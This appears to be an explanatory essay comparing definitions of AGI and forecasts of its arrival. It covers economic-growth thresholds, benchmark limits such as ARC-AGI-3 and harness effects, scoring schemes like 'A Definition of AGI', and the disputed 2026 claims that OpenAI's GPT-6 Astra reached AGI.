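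People at the same institute can disagree almost as much. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate between Barnett and his colleague Ege Erdil about when US growth will exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median was around 2035–2040 and Erdil's was around 2055–2060, although they used the same threshold and had access to much of the same research. Erdil expected this growth later because AI had been slow to improve at acting independently, using common sense and handling routine physical tasks, which he thinks are harder to automate than mathematics or coding.

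A 20-year gap between two forecasts of economic growth can therefore come entirely from differences between the forecasters. The same is true of a 20-year gap between a forecast of AGI and a forecast of growth, if different people made them. Only a survey like the XPT, in which the same people make forecasts for several definitions, can separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who is forecasting.

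### From ability to growth

Unlike the Direct Approach, some models include the steps between training an AI and transforming the economy. *GATE* (2025), for example, models how computation and better algorithms expand the set of tasks that AI can do, and how automating those tasks affects the economy. Each step gives a reason why an AI that could do most work might not produce 30% growth.

An AI worker has to be cheap enough to use. Barnett takes an estimate that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, running equally efficient software for an hour costs

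10¹⁵ × 3,600 / (4 × 10¹⁷) = $9.

That would undercut most workers in rich countries. If the software needed 100 times as much computation as the brain, it would cost $900 an hour, and companies would use it only for a few very valuable jobs. Falling chip prices would eventually bring the cost down far enough, but this could take years.

Companies then have to deploy the AI, and Barnett thinks this delay will probably be longer than a year, judging by other recent technologies. AI companies might also use most of their AI workers to improve AI before deploying them in the wider economy. One commenter on Barnett's essay for Epoch AI pointed out that his ten million AI workers, though few compared with the human labour force, would greatly outnumber the world's machine learning researchers, for whom the largest estimate the commenter could find was 300,000. If companies used the AI workers this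 way, AI abilities could increase very quickly with almost no effect on GDP statistics, which would help to explain why some forecasters expect superintelligence before explosive growth.

Barnett expected substantial regulation, which could also delay growth. The same commenter replied that governments might slow the public use of AI without slowing research inside a few companies. If so, regulation would delay the growth milestones more than the ability milestones, widening the gap between them.

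The physical world is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Suppose every product takes ten hours of work, and AI takes over four of them at almost no cost. That share is plausible for AI without robots, since Barnett cites research that people could do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely from home. If all the workers move to the remaining six hours of work, output rises by 67% and then stops rising. Spread over a decade, that adds about 5% a year to growth. Growth would reach 30% in a single year only if most of the change happened within about two years.

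If AI took over nine of every ten hours of work, output would rise tenfold. Spread steadily over ten years, that increase would add 26% a year, which could still fall slightly short of the threshold.

This example is pessimistic in assuming that people keep buying the same mix of products, since they could switch to those that AI makes cheaply. Barnett also notes that remote jobs produce a disproportionate share of US output, and he thinks automating intellectual work alone could raise growth many times over. The disagreement is largely about how easily the economy can replace manual work with intellectual work.

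Robots would remove much of this limit, but they have to be built first. According to *The industrial explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, growing about 12% a year. If output depended on robots in a fixed proportion, it couldn't grow by 30% a year at that pace. The same analysis tentatively estimates that abundant AI labour could cut the doubling time to around a year with current physical technology, which would be more than fast enough. Barnett added about four years to his forecast because robots were still unimpressive in 2023. His critic thought that was too long, since people could do the manual work under AI direction while factories built the robots.

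## Can a system meet these definitions without being general?

The questions Metaculus calls "general AI" rely on four tests, and a system could pass all four and be useless at everything else. A system with very broad ability could also fail them for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

People mean several things by generality. The most obvious is breadth, or competence at many kinds of task. Another is transfer, which means doing well at tasks unlike anything in the system's training. A general system should also keep learning from corrections, as new employees do. Finally, it should be reliable. One successful demonstration is enough for either Metaculus question, but most useful work takes many steps, and a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

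### Passing without generality

The easiest way to pass a published list of tests is to train for them. Someone who wanted to resolve the weak AGI question could fine-tune a single model by training it further on Winograd schemas, old SAT papers and recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge. The model might then meet every criterion but play other Atari games very badly.

The "unified" clause may not exclude this, because a fine-tuned model is a single network that could explain its own exam answers. A single network can also learn many unrelated skills. DeepMind's 2022 system Gato used the same weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. But Gato learned from examples of those tasks, and generally needed more training to learn new ones.

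ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, provides a real example of a narrow pass. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, which designed the games, hired researchers to build harnesses aimed at three of them. A harness is the software around a model that controls, for example, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness in a variant of one game, but 0% either way in another game. ARC Prize concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. However, neither of these games is among the three it lists as targets, so success may carry over to some unseen games but not others.

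ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made. The program has no ability of its own, so ARC Prize doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard.

The Direct Approach has a similar gap because *k*-performance applies to one task at a time. If a grandmaster needed thousands of moves to recognise a chess program, you still wouldn't know whether the program could write an email. Writing scientific papers is a much broader task than playing chess, but a model could pass the test for papers and still be unable to run a meeting or learn a colleague's preferences.

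### Failing despite generality

People are the clearest example that something can be general without meeting the definition, since few people, if any, could satisfy the whole strong AGI list. So if people have general intelligence, meeting every requirement on the list takes more than general intelligence.

An AI system could also fail to meet these definitions for reasons that have little to do with how general it is. It might be able to do any office job, and learn a new one in a week, but have no robot hands to build the model Ferrari. It might also write in a way that any judge would recognise as a machine's, so it would fail a Turing test and have a low *k*-performance.

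The test set-up can also hide an ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that this had happened to its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed long histories so that it could continue. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings. OpenAI wants its models to look good, but the complaint was reasonable, because the settings weren't instructions for winning a particular game and ARC Prize later found that similar ones greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's score.

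Here are examples of all four combinations:

| | Meets the definition | Doesn't meet the definition |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Constructed: an AI that can learn any job, has robot hands and passes every strong AGI test | Real: a well-educated adult who can't program, judged by the strong AGI list |
| **Not general** | Constructed: a model fine-tuned on every weak AGI test. Real, but only for one game: Opus 4.6 with a harness | Real: OpenAI's 2018 agent, which was good at Montezuma's Revenge but could do nothing else on the weak AGI list |

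### Why use narrow tests at all?

Narrow tests are defensible. When Anthony wrote his questions in 2020, no single system could hold a convincing conversation, do well in a maths exam and learn a hard video game, so it was natural to expect that a system that could do all three would be able to do a lot else. Narrow tests are also easier to check than a question such as "Can it learn anything a person can?"

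Still, this kind of inference has a poor record. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but couldn't hold a conversation.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is general when non-general systems are also likely to pass. Suppose you give a new system a 10% chance of being general, and you think a general system would pass a certain test 80% of the time. If non-general systems would pass 5% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate from 10% to 64%. If developers have trained for the test and non-general systems would pass 60% of the time, a pass should raise it only to 13%.

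ARC Prize thinks something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle is different, so memorising answers doesn't help. But a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what the hidden test contains.

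ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score. ARC Prize still credits the two ARC benchmarks with detecting the arrival of models that reason before they answer. So a pass can be good evidence of progress even if it does little to show that the system is general.

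### Measuring generality directly

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems separately for performance and breadth. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The researchers rated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as Virtuoso but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

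Morris and colleagues' scale makes it harder to mistake a brilliant chess program for AGI. To be rated as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. But they didn't supply the set of tasks, so two people using the scale could still disagree about whether a model is Emerging or Competent.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors, does specify the tasks. It borrows a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of cognitive tests, and divides general ability into ten parts worth ten points each. A score of 100% counts as AGI. These are the published scores:

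| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the project's website still gave only these two scores, and nobody appears to have published one for Astra.

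The most revealing scores are the zeros for long-term memory storage. The tests include remembering the plot of a film from last weekend, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Models often get around this weakness by rereading a huge amount of text each time, such as a whole code base. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they create an illusion of generality. They use a lot of computing power and work badly when a task depends on weeks of experience. But people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and no one calls them less intelligent for it, so the line between a workaround and an ability isn't obvious.

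The overall score also hides gaps. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet it would forget each day's work. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where the *s* values are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities more heavily, and at 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Averaging the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The original paper has 57% for GPT-5.)

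I trust the direction of this change more than its size. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks instead would give 39%, although GPT-5's memory would be just as bad in practice. The method does show how much one weakness can matter. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% would increase its ordinary average by only three points, but would raise its geometric mean from 16% to 55%.

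*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the list of ten abilities omits six of the 16 in an older version of the theory of human abilities, including smell, touch and the sense of movement. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to pick up a part of the model Ferrari. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, adds that the definition doesn't settle whether a system that acts only when prompted can pass. It also notes that researchers still have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight the results.

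The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. In *A Definition of AGI*, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, and many graduates would presumably score lower.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmark therefore tests how quickly a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and the hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones so that practising on those doesn't help much.

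If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more in the total. With a total of 62.7%, the AI could have solved every level using about 26% more actions than people needed, so the total isn't the percentage of games it solved.

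The human comparison is less demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. A typical person would probably fail some of the games. The benchmark for *h* also comes only from people who completed the level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Astra's scores six months later depended heavily on the harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on its reasoning effort, and at least 96.7% at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter.

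Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". The Provider Adapter changes what the model can remember, so that phrase doesn't describe it well, but scores from it still can't be compared directly with scores from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

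Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This is good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tasks, but only to small games with fixed rules and a definite goal.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. BusinessToday's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes Brockman saying that the AGI era could have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one".

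Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived with Astra. But he had already made the same claim in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), so Astra can't be what first convinced him. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026).

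Marcus also complained that Huang gave no evidence and no definition. Marcus's own standard was a list of ten criteria he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of them. The list comes from a bet and includes making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, which almost no human could do. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a standard much closer to an ordinary person's abilities.

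The consultancy Forrester accused critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets a definition the firm published in August 2025. But Forrester places Astra at a stage of AGI that requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, which is an odd standard for general intelligence. Forrester also says that Astra barely meets two of its three criteria, and describes the third as "the thin leg".

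ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied much of the evidence, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched the benchmark that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so the accusation of changing the standard afterwards is less convincing here.

OpenAI and Nvidia do have definitions, even though Huang didn't use one in his announcement. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nvidia's is a system that gets top scores in professional certifications and standardised tests across a range of fields. This is how the public evidence on Astra compares with the main definitions:

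| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI question | Not yet | No public run of Montezuma's Revenge that meets the conditions |
| Strong AGI question | No | No model Ferrari and no two-hour Turing test |
| Barnett's Turing test, Kapor-Kurzweil bet | Unknown | Nobody appears to have run either test |
| Direct Approach | Unknown | Nobody appears to have measured how much of its text an expert judge needs |
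| 30% growth in world output | No | The world economy hasn't grown that fast |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent | Strong results in many fields, but no test of most tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably not | It requires full marks, including for long-term memory |
| ARC Prize's definition | Not established | Fast learning, but only in small, closed games |
| OpenAI's definition | Not established | No evidence that it outperforms people at most valuable work |
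| Nvidia's definition | Probably | Leading models do very well in exams |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | No | One or two criteria out of ten, by Marcus's count |
| Forrester's definition | Yes, according to Forrester | Tool-building and learning within a session |

Nvidia's definition is the easiest for Astra to meet, but it doesn't distinguish Astra from earlier systems. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Researchers later disputed that ranking, but AI systems' exam scores have risen a great deal since. If top exam results are enough, AGI probably arrived well before September 2026.

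Most of the disagreement about Astra is therefore about definitions, but some of it is about evidence that doesn't exist yet. Astra is clearly broad. OpenAI demonstrated it formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. Its ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that it can adapt to unfamiliar problems. We have less evidence about its reliability, since one successful demonstration doesn't show how often the same task fails. Axios noted at the launch that nobody yet knew how well Astra could do advanced work without critical errors.

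The biggest gap in the evidence is whether Astra can learn over time. Forrester points out that what Astra learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games disappeared when the run ended. A better test would be to give Astra an unfamiliar job for a month, correct its mistakes and see whether it stopped making them. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this because its designers made every game short enough for a person to finish in about 20 minutes.
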